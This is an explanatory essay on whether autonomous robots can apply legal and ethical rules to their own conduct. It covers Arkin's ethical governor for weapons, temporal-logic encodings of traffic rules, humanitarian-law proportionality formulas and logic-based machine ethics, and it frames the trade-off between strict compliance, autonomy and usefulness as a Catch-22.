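# Whether Autonomous Robots Can Enforce Legal and Ethical Rules on Themselves, and the Catch-22 of Programmed Compliance

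## Why a robot working alone must apply the rules itself

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in the physical world without a human approving each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, but others include tractors that till fields unattended, robots that carry hospital supplies, and weapons that select and attack targets. These machines do things that the law regulates when people do them, and that people often have moral views about too. A human driver may stop at a red light out of conscience, fear of losing a licence or because a police car is behind, but the only thing on board a driverless car that can make it obey the light is its control system.

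Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a robot working alone can keep itself within legal and ethical rules and still do the work its owner wants. Some think engineers can write the rules into the robot in advance. Others reply that no program captures law and ethics fully. A third group expects robots to learn to interpret the rules, and a fourth would leave enforcement to the people and institutions around the robot.

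### What "autonomous" means for a robot

ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks on the basis of current state and sensing, "without human intervention". This sense of the word is less demanding than the philosophical one and does not involve free will. It allows for degrees of autonomy, which depend on how well the machine decides and how little it relies on people. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the same wording.

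Lin, Bekey and Abney's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Navy's research office, also requires that a robot, once switched on, run without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. By this definition, a remotely piloted Predator drone is a robot to the extent that it navigates for itself, but a child's remote-controlled car is not. Lawyers sometimes define robots more broadly. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) treats autonomy as a spectrum with remotely operated machines at its lower end, and counts even a traffic light as a very simple robot because it executes a program. Compliance is hardly a problem for remotely operated machines, because the operator is there to keep them within the rules, as when a surgeon steers a surgical robot throughout an operation.

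Engineers commonly describe a more independent machine as running in a loop. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) bases its proofs on a version in which the program initialises itself and then repeats three steps for as long as the robot is on. First it senses, updating its record of its own internal state and the situation around it. Then it plans by computing the actions it could take. Several lines of action may be open at once, and a supervisory part of the program chooses between them. Finally, it acts. To affect what the robot does, a rule usually has to influence the planning step, before the motors turn.

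*When Driver Error Becomes Programming Error* (Inside Science, 2015) reports an example that Chris Gerdes, a professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, gave at a scientific meeting in San Jose. An illegally parked car blocks the street, and the only way around it is to cross double lines, which is against the law. Gerdes said almost everyone would cross them. An autonomous car programmed never to break the law might just sit there.

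His team had already seen a harmless version of this on a racetrack. Their driverless Audi, nicknamed Shelley, came within fractions of a second of a champion amateur driver, David Vodden. Vodden once drove outside the marked lines to shorten the route, but Shelley's program kept it inside them.

Suppose the car's sensors detect a parked car ahead, a double line and an empty oncoming lane. The planner can have the car wait, cross the line, or perhaps reverse and find another street. The rule forbids crossing, so if the car cannot reverse either, it waits. Each pass through the loop gives the same result until somebody moves the parked car, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

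### Rules for people and rules for a robot's conduct

For a robot, self-enforcement means applying rules to its own conduct. This is different from policing people, and a robot could do one well and the other badly. Lin and colleagues imagine battlefield robots that watch soldiers and report unethical behaviour to command, which is enforcing the law on others. If the same robot holds its fire because the figure in a doorway is a civilian, it is applying a rule to itself.

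Leenes and Lucivero (2015), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, give the most useful map of this ground. They separate regulation that aims to influence human behaviour from regulation whose scope is the behaviour of robots, and they distinguish three ways in which the two subjects, law and robots, can meet:

- Laws on robots are requirements imposed from outside, such as a safety standard that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine.
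- Laws by robots work through the machine upon people. A car that will not start until its passengers have fastened their seat belts is an example.
- Laws in robots are norms built into the machine so that its own behaviour complies.

Self-enforcement falls under the category of "laws in robots". Leenes and Lucivero argue that because robots have artificial agency, designers and regulators must ask how to make robots' behaviour comply with legal norms. They propose regulation by design as one way to do this. In their examples, a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family, and a street-cleaning robot has to observe traffic regulations, as an automated car does.

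Before cars could drive themselves, the law had little need for this category because it could divide duties between the people who make cars and the people who drive them. *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the division with brakes. Detailed technical rules tell designers, suppliers and manufacturers how to build them, but manufacturers need not ensure that anyone uses the brakes at the right moment. That duty falls on the driver, who must drive with "due care and attention" but need not know how the brakes work. The rules for makers are precise and fairly easy to translate into code, while the rules for drivers are deliberately vague so that they can cover circumstances nobody foresaw.

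When a car has no driver, the driver's legal duties must pass to the car or to another person. Speed limits are simple to transfer, since the software must keep the car below the limit. The British Highway Code's instruction to use all mirrors effectively throughout a journey is harder to transfer, because a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors. McLachlan and colleagues also ask who takes on the driver's duty to see that children wear their seat belts. The legislator has to decide whether the car should check the belts and stop if a child unfastens one, or whether the duty should pass to the nearest responsible adult, even one who is only a passenger.

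Leenes and colleagues point out that rules for robots are really addressed to those who design, build and work with them, because regulation tries to influence people, or other entities with legal capacity, and robots have none. A European Union report took a similar view of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself). The report, as quoted in Robohub's *Law-abiding robots*, held that those laws must bind designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

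The objection seems right about who owes the duty and whom a court can punish. The engineering problem remains, however, because people owe the duty but a machine's conduct fulfils or breaches it. A manufacturer who must answer for a car's conduct is not in the car, so the car itself has to stop at the red light.

A legal rule is a requirement that a legislature, court, treaty or other recognised authority has laid down and that officials can enforce. An ethical rule is a requirement that people consider morally binding, whether or not any authority has enacted it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a nurse robot that follows an ethical rule when it sets aside a request to fetch water because another patient is in distress. Legal and ethical rules can differ, as they do on Gerdes's street, where crossing the line is illegal but few people would call it wrong.

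The use of weapons in armed conflict is subject to two rules of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

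The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed an "ethical governor" to check a robot's proposed actions against such rules, describes proportionality more loosely. In an interview in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), he described it as choosing a weapon that can destroy the target with no more damage to the surroundings than necessary. An attack can pass that test and still fail the legal one, because even the least destructive weapon that can destroy the target may kill too many civilians relative to the target's military value.

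### The argument for necessity

Many writers assume that an autonomous robot must keep itself within the rules. *Next Generation Robotics* (2016) defines autonomy as achieving a goal independently of human input "while conforming to a set of rules or laws". *Ethics and Trust*, the report of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, says that once a system makes decisions by itself, "we must be certain" that it will act safely and ethically. Such writers mostly leave their reasoning implicit.

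Premise 1: The legal and ethical rules for an activity still apply when a robot carries it out and no human is present.

Premise 2: When the robot is about to break a rule, nobody outside it can intervene in time.

If a robot must follow a rule and no one can correct its conduct in time, only its own control system can ensure that it complies.

Conclusion: The robot's own control system must secure compliance.

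The most secure of these claims is that rules still apply when no people are present. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* describes a robot taxi that does not carry out an order because doing so would break the law even if no one were watching. Most traffic rules surely do still apply on an empty street at night. Rules written around the human body, like the one about mirrors, are a partial exception because their purpose still applies but their wording does not.

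*Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that not everyone in the industry accepts the principle that autonomous vehicles should follow the law. The Stanford researchers defend a qualified version of the principle, in which cars owe a duty of care to other road users and meet it by following traffic law except when necessary to avoid a collision. Read literally, that exception does not cover crossing the double line to pass the parked car, since doing so only avoids a delay.

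Whether anyone can intervene in time depends heavily on the robot. Lin and colleagues observe that modern aircraft move too fast for humans to make some decisions in time, and they ask how long a robot would need to give a supervising soldier to override its decision to fire. Cars are slower, but a car at 35 miles per hour still covers about 16 metres every second, so it would travel more than 30 metres in the two seconds a remote supervisor might need to understand the scene and react.

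On Gerdes's street, however, the premise that a robot has no time to consult a person is false, because the car is standing still. Someone in a control room could look through its cameras and approve the crossing, and a minute's delay would probably hurt nobody. A robot that needs a person on call for such cases is not fully autonomous, though one may well find that acceptable. The premise is strong for choices that must be made in a fraction of a second, and weak for any machine that can stop safely and wait for advice, which a car often can and an aircraft in flight generally cannot.

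The last premise is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues distinguish robots that are "operationally moral" from those with "functional morality". An operationally moral robot works in a context so limited that its designers can foresee every option it will face and program a suitable response to each, so it never has to evaluate which rule applies or which of two conflicting rules comes first. A functionally moral robot can, to some extent, assess and respond to moral considerations itself. Lin and colleagues give three reasons why operational morality will not be enough for many applications: robots are gaining autonomy, they will meet influences their designers could not anticipate, and the technology is too complex for engineers to predict how it will behave on new inputs.

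"The robot must apply the rules itself" can mean two things. The modest reading is that something built into the machine before it operates must produce lawful behaviour. This is programmed compliance, and a fixed speed limiter achieves it for one rule. The ambitious reading is that the robot must work out what a rule requires in a situation nobody prepared it for. The three premises support only the modest reading. The ambitious one also needs the premise that the robot will meet unforeseen situations, and how plausible that is depends on where the robot works. It is hard to deny for a city taxi but may be untrue for a machine in a fenced yard. Arkin limited the settings his work had to cover. He told Weng that his group did not try to capture all the laws of war, only those relevant to narrow operations such as clearing a building or countering snipers.

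Part of the enforcement can sometimes happen outside the machine. McLachlan and colleagues mention an early scheme by Charles Adler, who embedded magnetic plates in the road to activate the speed governor of any vehicle passing over them and slow it to 24 kilometres per hour. The trigger was in the road, but the scheme still needed a device in the vehicle to slow it down.

The argument also does not establish how reliable the compliance has to be. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask for software that guarantees obedience to law and ethics at any time. Lin and colleagues ask for a machine that performs better than human soldiers, particularly in committing fewer war crimes, rather than one that is ethically infallible. They admit that this appears to be a low standard. The argument shows only that compliance has to come from the robot itself, so the demand for a guarantee needs a separate defence.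 That defence might be that one faulty program may run in thousands of machines at once, or that the public will not forgive a robot what it forgives a person.

### The Catch-22

If one wants the guarantee, three aims conflict: the robot should work alone, its compliance should be guaranteed, and it should be useful. The car on Gerdes's street can meet any two of them. If it obeys the line strictly and consults nobody, it is autonomous and law-abiding but stays stuck behind the obstruction. If its makers allow it to cross when crossing seems reasonable, it gets its passengers home without help, but it now breaks rules on its own judgement, so its makers can promise only that it usually judges well. If it calls a human with the authority to direct traffic around the obstruction, it may get past lawfully, but it no longer works alone.

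The Catch-22 of programmed compliance is that a robot may work alone only if it applies the rules itself, yet applying them strictly can stop it from working, and applying them loosely doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. This three-part form is a reconstruction from points that engineers and lawyers usually make separately.

The phrase "Catch-22" has been applied to self-driving cars since the 2010s. *Self-driving cars may need to be bad drivers to succeed*, an article on the technology news site SlashGear, described manufacturers as being in "a Catch 22 situation" after police stopped a slow-moving Google car. If manufacturers build cars to follow the law as written, the cars must share the road with drivers who mostly do not. If they program in human habits, such as speeding or rolling through stops at junctions, they expose themselves to legal controversy. This version has two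 bad options where the reconstruction has three, and the manufacturer is the one who faces them. It omits the option of asking a human. SlashGear's writer had talked to many of the teams then building such cars and concluded that none had found the correct answer.

The three aims in the Catch-22 are compatible on a clear road and conflict only when the robot cannot do its task without breaking a rule. The Catch-22 therefore does not prove that autonomous robots are impossible. *Next Generation Robotics* calls for autonomous systems to detect such conflicts and have a way to "fail" gracefully, which amounts to giving up useful operation for a while. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Stalling once a year would only inconvenience a taxi's passengers, but stalling on every street with deliveries would make the taxi commercially unviable.

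Another solution is to change the rule. If the traffic code allowed drivers to cross a double line to pass a stationary obstruction when the oncoming lane was clear, Gerdes's car could cross legally. But the car would still have to decide whether the vehicle ahead is an obstruction or is merely waiting for a pedestrian, and how much empty road makes a lane clear. Human drivers make these judgments at a glance and are held responsible for the result afterwards. The car's makers would have to either specify the answers in advance or trust the car to find them.

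## The view that rules can be programmed in advance

The case for programming rules into a robot before it operates rests on a similarity between law and software. Many legal rules attach a command to a condition ("if the light is red, stop"), and much of any program takes the same form. If engineers can define the condition so that the robot's sensors can detect whether it is met, the robot can check the rule on every pass through its control loop without getting tired or impatient. Its makers can also read the rule afterwards, which matters when a court wants to know why the robot acted as it did.

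People who hold this view usually claim only that enough of law or ethics can be programmed for a particular job. Arkin's design for military robots is the most fully worked-out example. Computer scientists have also tried to program traffic law, and John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University have stated ethical principles as formulas. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further and argues that the ideal of the rule of law itself calls for automation.

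### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2006 Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policy makers in the first year, design a system in the second, and build and test a proof of concept in the third. The hypothesis behind the work, given in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016), is that autonomous weapons could ultimately behave more humanely than human soldiers. One reason, according to *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016), is that a robot never needs to plead self-defence, so its designers can make it value civilian lives above its own survival, which a soldier could hardly do.

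The governor sits between the robot's control system and its weapons. It takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe bounds. When the control system generates an unethical lethal response, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with the "null response", meaning that the robot does not attack.

To decide which responses are unethical, the software first turns sensor data and mission information into true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the designated kill zone, or that it is close to a medical facility. It recomputes these on every cycle. It then compares them with two sets of constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire on a given mission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement alone. The prohibition that protects cultural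 property has this logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are true, the robot may not fire. The full sequence of checks runs as follows:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and military necessity exists.
2. The robot has identified the target with sufficient certainty.
3. Every prohibition is false of the proposed attack.
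4. At least one obligation to attack is true.
5. A search through the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions finds an attack that is proportionate.

If any condition is not met, the robot does not fire. Requiring an obligation to fire is unusual, since the law of war consists mostly of prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues insist on it because when a robot fires only if its orders require it, each shot is easier to trace to the people who wrote those orders.

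The search for a proportionate attack also comes closer to the legal test than Arkin's informal description of proportionality. Even after finding the least harmful option, the governor blocks the attack if the expected civilian damage is too high for the target's importance, which a human sets beforehand.

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, a drone with orders to attack enemy soldiers inside kill zones finds a group of them at a funeral. The programmers had set the control system to attack any enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property, and the planning software received the reason so that it could inform the commander. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

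In another run, the drone encountered an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No rule prohibited attacking the convoy itself, so the governor searched for a position from which to release a bomb. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments and selected one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The software permitted that risk because the target's assigned importance allowed limited civilian harm.

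These runs show that the logic works as intended when it has the facts, which the simulator supplies from its map, including the location of the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot will be able to discriminate targets accurately, an ability they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expect better sensors and shared battlefield data to eventually help robots outperform humans. Without that ability, a robot correctly programmed not to shoot civilians could still shoot them because it misidentified them.

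### Constraints, guilt and responsibility

The governor is the last check before the weapon fires. Arkin's design also places constraints earlier, inside each of the robot's behaviours, the small routines that turn a stimulus directly into a response. He explained to Weng that these constraints are meant to make each behaviour propose the right action before the governor checks it. The funeral scenario could not test these constraints because its control system always proposed an attack.

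A third component, the ethical adaptor, deals with attacks that pass every check and still turn out badly. After each attack the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it had predicted. If the result is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the adaptor increases a number that stands for guilt. (Arkin's group stresses that the robot does not feel anything.) The increase is

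guilt = a × (σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ − θ)

The four quantities n₁ to n₄ are friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, and excess damage to civilian buildings. Each σ is a weight. The term τ comes from operators' input, and θ is a threshold they set for the robot before the mission. The value of a decreases as the mission becomes more important.

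In the group's example, a robotic helicopter predicts no civilian harm and drops a guided bomb, which kills two civilians and badly damages a nearby building. The weights are 1 for a civilian casualty, 50 for a misjudged level of civilian casualties and 25 for a misjudged level of structural damage, and a is 0.75 for a mission of medium importance. With τ and θ left out, the sum is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. That exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor disables the bombs. The helicopter uses missiles on its next target and kills more civilians than predicted, which brings the total to the maximum of 100. All its weapons then stay off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission, but the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

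Arkin and colleagues say they chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the structure of the formula also reflects moral choices. Most of the 57.75 points come from the wrong prediction. Two civilian deaths that the plan had allowed for would add at most 1.5 points, while a single friendly casualty carries infinite weight and disables everything. On a highly important mission, where a is 0.5, the same bombing would add only 38.5 points. One could defend each choice, but someone has to make it before the robot takes off.

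The adaptor makes a repeat less likely by taking weapons away. It does not correct the faulty estimate that led to the deaths, so the helicopter's estimate for its second attack in the example is also wrong. The group designed a later review that could turn such errors into new prohibitions, but had not built it.

The fourth component, the responsibility advisor, is for the people who send the robot out. Before a mission, an operator logs in with a name, military number and date of last training, and selects a mission that a commander has approved. The advisor then displays the mission's obligations one by one, with related cases from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator has to accept each one, then type their name to take responsibility.

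The advisor also manages overrides. In the design, the robot can fire only if a variable called permission-to-fire is true, and the operator's override reverses the value the governor has set. Overriding a refusal to fire takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and the operator must first read and tick off every prohibition that the attack would violate. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. One person can override a permission to fire without giving an explanation. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that allows firing, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

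This is a definite answer to the Catch-22. The robot obeys its rules strictly, and only humans may make exceptions. While they are doing so, the designers no longer count the robot as autonomous but treat it as an extension of the soldier. Strict obedience has few drawbacks for a weapon, because holding fire usually breaks no law. A car has no such harmless default, because stopping is an offence on many roads.

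The evidence for the advisor is thin. The group had built part of it, and in the feasibility test an experimenter played a naive user on two missions. One was the funeral, and the other was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one who was wounded. In both cases the advisor displayed the relevant obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the display works, but the group had not yet finished the experiments on whether reading it makes operators more likely to follow the law.

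Arkin limited the project in other ways besides restricting it to narrow operations. He told Weng that his group mostly kept machine learning out of the military system for fear that a robot in the field would start to generalise about whom it may target, though learning after a mission was acceptable. He also said that such systems belong in high-intensity war between states and not in counter-insurgency, where their behaviour would be harder to predict. The funeral scenario is somewhat at odds with this limit because it comes from the war against the Taliban. Arkin never intended anyone to field the system, and he presented it as one way to do the job without claiming it was the best.

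### The governor in the clinic

Arkin later adapted the design for medicine. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, which makes their feelings hard to read and can strain their relations with caregivers. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin describe a robot that attends therapy sessions and intervenes when someone's dignity is under threat. The military governor only had to grant or refuse permission, but a mediator needs a choice of interventions, so they replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each with its own response.

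The six rules come from clinical manuals and research on therapy. Four call for intervention when the patient yells, uses foul language, interrupts or stays silent for a long time. The other two concern a patient who leaves early and anyone at risk of harm. The rules define ordinary words in terms of what a sensor can measure. For "yelling", the robot measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, and the rule applies when the voice stays above that average by a set margin for a set time. "Interrupting" means that the patient's speech overlaps the caregiver's and consists of more than sounds such as "uh-huh". A pressure sensor in the seat detects whether the patient has left, with a delay so that shifting in the chair does not count.

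All of these definitions can misfire. For example, a patient who arrives shouting sets a high average, so later shouting may never count as yelling. Shim and Arkin leave the thresholds for experiments to settle. Shim later ran the model on a humanoid robot in staged situations, showed videos of the results to people aged 60 or older, and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately (*Intervening Ethical Governor*). Unlike the military simulations, this study tested whether people affected by such rules agree with how a robot applies them, although watching a video is much easier than being the patient.

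Most of the medical governor's six rules describe the patient's conduct, and the robot's duty is to intervene when the patient departs from them. The governor therefore supports the claim that engineers can encode norms, but it provides less evidence about whether a robot can keep its own conduct within them.

### How a traffic rule becomes a formula

Arkin's prohibitions describe a single moment, such as when a target is near a landmark. Driving rules often cover a stretch of time, and a rule also has to distinguish what a driver does from what a driver ought to do. Logicians have developed one language for expressing time and another for expressing obligation.

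Deontic logic adds an operator O, for "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. An act p is forbidden if O(not p) holds, and permitted otherwise. Arkin told Weng that the attraction of such a framework is its transparency, because a system that uses it can explain its decisions to a person. His group mostly used simpler predicate logic, since the laws of war state many prohibitions explicitly.

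Even these bare definitions reveal a drafting mistake. If a programmer enters a flat ban on crossing double lines and a separate permission to cross them when going around an obstruction, the two contradict each other, because a permission is just the absence of a ban. The programmer has to write the exception into the conditions of the ban.

Temporal logic describes sequences of moments. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment", X means "at the next moment", and "p U q" means that p holds at every moment until q does, and that q does eventually hold. The rule that keeps the car on Gerdes's street behind the parked vehicle needs only the first of these operators:

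G ¬(double ∧ over)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The predicate *double* is true when the marking beside the car is a double line, and *over* is true when any part of the car is on or beyond that marking. A camera can usually determine whether *double* is true, while determining *over* requires the car's dimensions and its position to within a few centimetres. Before each move, the planner can test every candidate path against the formula. Waiting satisfies the formula, but driving around the parked vehicle violates it as soon as a wheel touches the line.

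A car that never moves again satisfies this formula perfectly. What the passengers want is F *arrived*, and if one joins the two requirements,

G ¬(double ∧ over) ∧ F arrived

then no path satisfies both for as long as the vehicle stays put and there is no other route. This is the Catch-22 for a strictly obedient car, written in one line.

Now suppose that the law allows a driver to cross in order to pass a stationary obstruction. The obvious amendment is to forbid crossing unless the lane ahead is blocked, but this fails halfway through the manoeuvre. Once the car is alongside the parked vehicle, nothing blocks the road ahead of it any more, and it is suddenly in breach. The exception has to apply at the moment the car starts to cross, and the car must then be bound to finish the manoeuvre and return. If *start* is true when the car is not yet over a double line but will be at the next moment,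 and the car begins in its own lane, one can write:

G (start → (blocked ∧ clear ∧ X (passing U back)))

In words, whenever the car starts to cross, its lane must be blocked and the oncoming lane clear, and from the next moment it must be passing the obstruction until it is back. Besides *double* and *over*, the robot now has to establish four things:

- *blocked*: a stationary object occupies the lane ahead and leaves too little room to pass within the lane.
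- *clear*: no oncoming road user will reach the stretch that the car needs before the car has left it.
- *passing*: the car is moving around the object and not simply driving on in the wrong lane.
- *back*: the whole car is inside its own lane again.

Of these, *clear* is the most demanding, because it requires a prediction. If going around takes six seconds and 30 metres, an oncoming car at 30 miles per hour covers about 80 metres in that time, so the robot needs to see roughly 110 metres of empty lane past a vehicle that blocks part of its view. For *blocked*, a programmer can use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators, to require that the vehicle ahead has stood still for 30 seconds. But the last car in a queue at a red light also meets that condition. The formula is exact, but its predicates are still as vague as the ordinary words they stand for.

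People have been encoding traffic law in this way for decades. In the early 1990s a Dutch project called TRACS built a formal model of the national traffic rules to teach traffic law. The work ended up testing the law's drafting as much as the software. When the researchers entered two paragraphs of the law and applied them literally to a simple situation with three road users, the result was wrong about the positions of two of them.

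In 2020 Sebastian Maierhofer, Matthias Althoff and colleagues in Munich translated German motorway rules, including those on safe distance, speed and stopping, into metric temporal logic and checked recorded traffic against them. Their safe-distance rule contains an exception much like the one for the parked car. If another vehicle cuts in, the driver behind has a set time to restore the gap before it counts as a breach. Such work shows that engineers can make a useful part of a traffic code precise enough for a computer to check. However, the recordings already gave each vehicle's position and lane, which a car on the road has to work out for itself.

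### Humanitarian law as a set of tests

Arkin's assumption about perception looks more manageable if explicit rules handle only part of the task. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose a hybrid in which learned components, such as neural networks, would interpret the scene, list the possible attacks and predict their results. A separate set of explicit rules would then apply the legal tests to each possible attack. They accept opaque methods in the learned components because the law does not prescribe how a commander should estimate civilian harm or military advantage, but they hold that the legal tests should be open to inspection.

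They take the tests from the cycle that armed forces already use to choose targets, which runs from analysing goals to assessing the results of an attack. Let IH be the incidental harm to civilians expected from a decision, and MA its expected military advantage. Proportionality becomes a ceiling on a ratio:

IH / MA ≤ p

An attack above the threshold p is illegal. A second formula covers the duty to minimise harm by selecting the option with the lowest ratio. A third covers Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a commander who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage to choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

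The formulas make it possible to check the translation, which has problems. Suppose one way of attacking has an expected harm of 1 and an advantage of 2, and another has a harm of 3 and an advantage of 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, so the rule for minimising harm selects the attack that causes three times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues note that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but the formula goes further by allowing extra harm in fixed proportion to any gain in advantage.

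The formula for Article 57(3) has a more obvious fault. It selects the first of two targets if the advantages are similar and the first is less harmful, and otherwise selects the second. When the advantages differ, the article does not apply, yet the formula still selects whichever target is listed second. A programmer could fix this quickly, but the error suggests that a lawyer who approves an encoding needs to read the formula as well as the explanation beside it.

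The larger difficulty is where the numbers come from. Kwik and colleagues suggest that human annotators score possible outcomes for values such as military advantage and the lives of civilians, and that a model learn from these examples to score new outcomes. The explicit test is then easy to inspect, but much of the legal judgement is made when the annotators assign scores and when someone chooses p.

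They wrote a position paper and did not build or test anything. They concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, and expect easier tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become feasible first. That seems the right way to defend the proposal. A weapon that distinguishes poorly between military and civilian objects might still be lawful underwater, where there may be no civilians.

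### Ethical principles in logic

Laws are already written down, but a programmer must first decide which ethical principles to encode, and one common method is to ask experts. A well-known system of this kind, by Michael and Susan Anderson, scores actions by how far they satisfy duties such as doing good and respecting autonomy, and learns from ethicists' verdicts how to weigh the scores. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object that intuitions are inconsistent and that experts' intuitions are probably no better than other people's. They would rather derive the principles from what it means to act for a reason.

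*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) sets out the underlying argument. Some behaviour, such as a hiccup or a mosquito's bite, has only physical causes. Behaviour counts as action if the agent's reasons can also explain it, as when someone holds their breath to stop the hiccups. Reasons are universal, in that whatever justifies an act for one person justifies it for anyone to whom the same reasons apply.

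Suppose a shopper steals a watch because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches away and nobody could get away with it. The shopper's reasons therefore undermine themselves when everyone acts on them. Hooker concludes that such incoherent reasons cannot explain the theft, so it is mere behaviour rather than an exercise of autonomy. On this view, a truly autonomous machine would be ethical because it would always act on coherent reasons.

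Hooker and Kim turn this into a formula. An action plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) means that agent a takes conditions C as sufficient reason for act A. The plan passes the test of generalisation only if

◇P (C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for every agent x", and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe what follows. So the agent must be able to rationally believe, as the thief cannot, that it could still have its reasons and carry out the act if everyone adopted the same plan.

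The plan must also be as general as the agent's real reasons. Otherwise an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss could pass the test by describing the circumstances so narrowly that hardly anyone else would share them.

The driver on Gerdes's street passes this test. "If a parked car blocks my lane and the oncoming lane is clear, I will go around" still works if everybody does it. "If I am in a hurry and other drivers will make way, I will go around" probably does not, because nobody would be left to make way. The formula therefore permits the first crossing but probably not the second, while the law on that street forbids both.

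Hooker and Kim add two further principles. An agent may not adopt a plan that it must rationally believe interferes with other people's ethical plans, and among the plans that pass these tests it should choose one that produces the most expected benefit. They apply this to a machine that reminds a patient to take medicine. Should it tell a supervisor if the patient refuses? The Andersons' system answers no, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that telling the supervisor does not in itself stop the patient from doing anything. If it would cost the patient some privileges, a rule that respects autonomy is:

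consented ∧ ¬took medicine ⇒ notify

A patient who plans to take the medicine and enjoy the privileges never meets the condition, and neither does one who has not consented. The rule therefore cannot interfere with either patient's plan.

One can doubt the step from having incoherent reasons to not acting at all. "They wanted a watch and thought nobody would catch them" seems a good explanation of a theft, even if the thief could not want everyone to reason that way. More importantly for robots, Hooker uses "autonomous" in a different sense from ISO. A robot that is autonomous in ISO's sense can still behave terribly, whereas in Hooker's sense a machine that behaves unethically is, to that extent, not acting autonomously. His conclusion is therefore true largely by definition, and it gives no assurance about any particular robot until someone has checked that robot's reasons.

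This objection does not defeat the formulas, because they apply even if the machine is not an agent. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent and ask which rules a programmer can ethically put into a machine. People must still identify the real reasons behind each rule and supply the facts, such as whether a patient's consent was informed or what a shop would do if everybody stole. Their method is therefore useful for checking a rule book before the robot operates, but less useful when the robot meets a case the rules do not cover.

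### The argument from the rule of law

The arguments so far claim that the rules can be programmed. MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that programming them is also desirable, because it would serve the purpose of the rule of law, which is for people to live under principles applied impartially for the benefit of all. Human officials are partial, biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted, and they cannot work out all the consequences of the principles they apply. Robots could be free of these failings. MacIntosh concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible.

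He anticipates the objection that biased people will write the programs. He answers that they can do so without the pressure of events, while colleagues, legislators and interest groups check the work. He adds that a robot does not have to master the whole of law, just as a police officer does not have to know how to select a jury. It needs to do one job at least as well as the fallible people who do it now.

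Much of this concerns robots that apply the law to others, but the argument may be stronger for a robot's own conduct. People are usually most partial when they judge themselves, and a driver who is late for work is a poor judge of whether the amber light left time to stop. A robot has no such reason to be partial, but its manufacturer may want faster journeys. The outside checks MacIntosh hopes for will help only if outsiders can see the program.

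MacIntosh, a defender of robot law, thinks the higher functions of law and morality are the easiest to automate, and the low-level perception people share with animals is the hard part. Tax software can find an incorrect payment once it has the figures, but when he wrote, it was very hard to get a machine to recognise a signature on a cheque. Machines have become far better at such tasks since then, which on his account removes the main obstacle.

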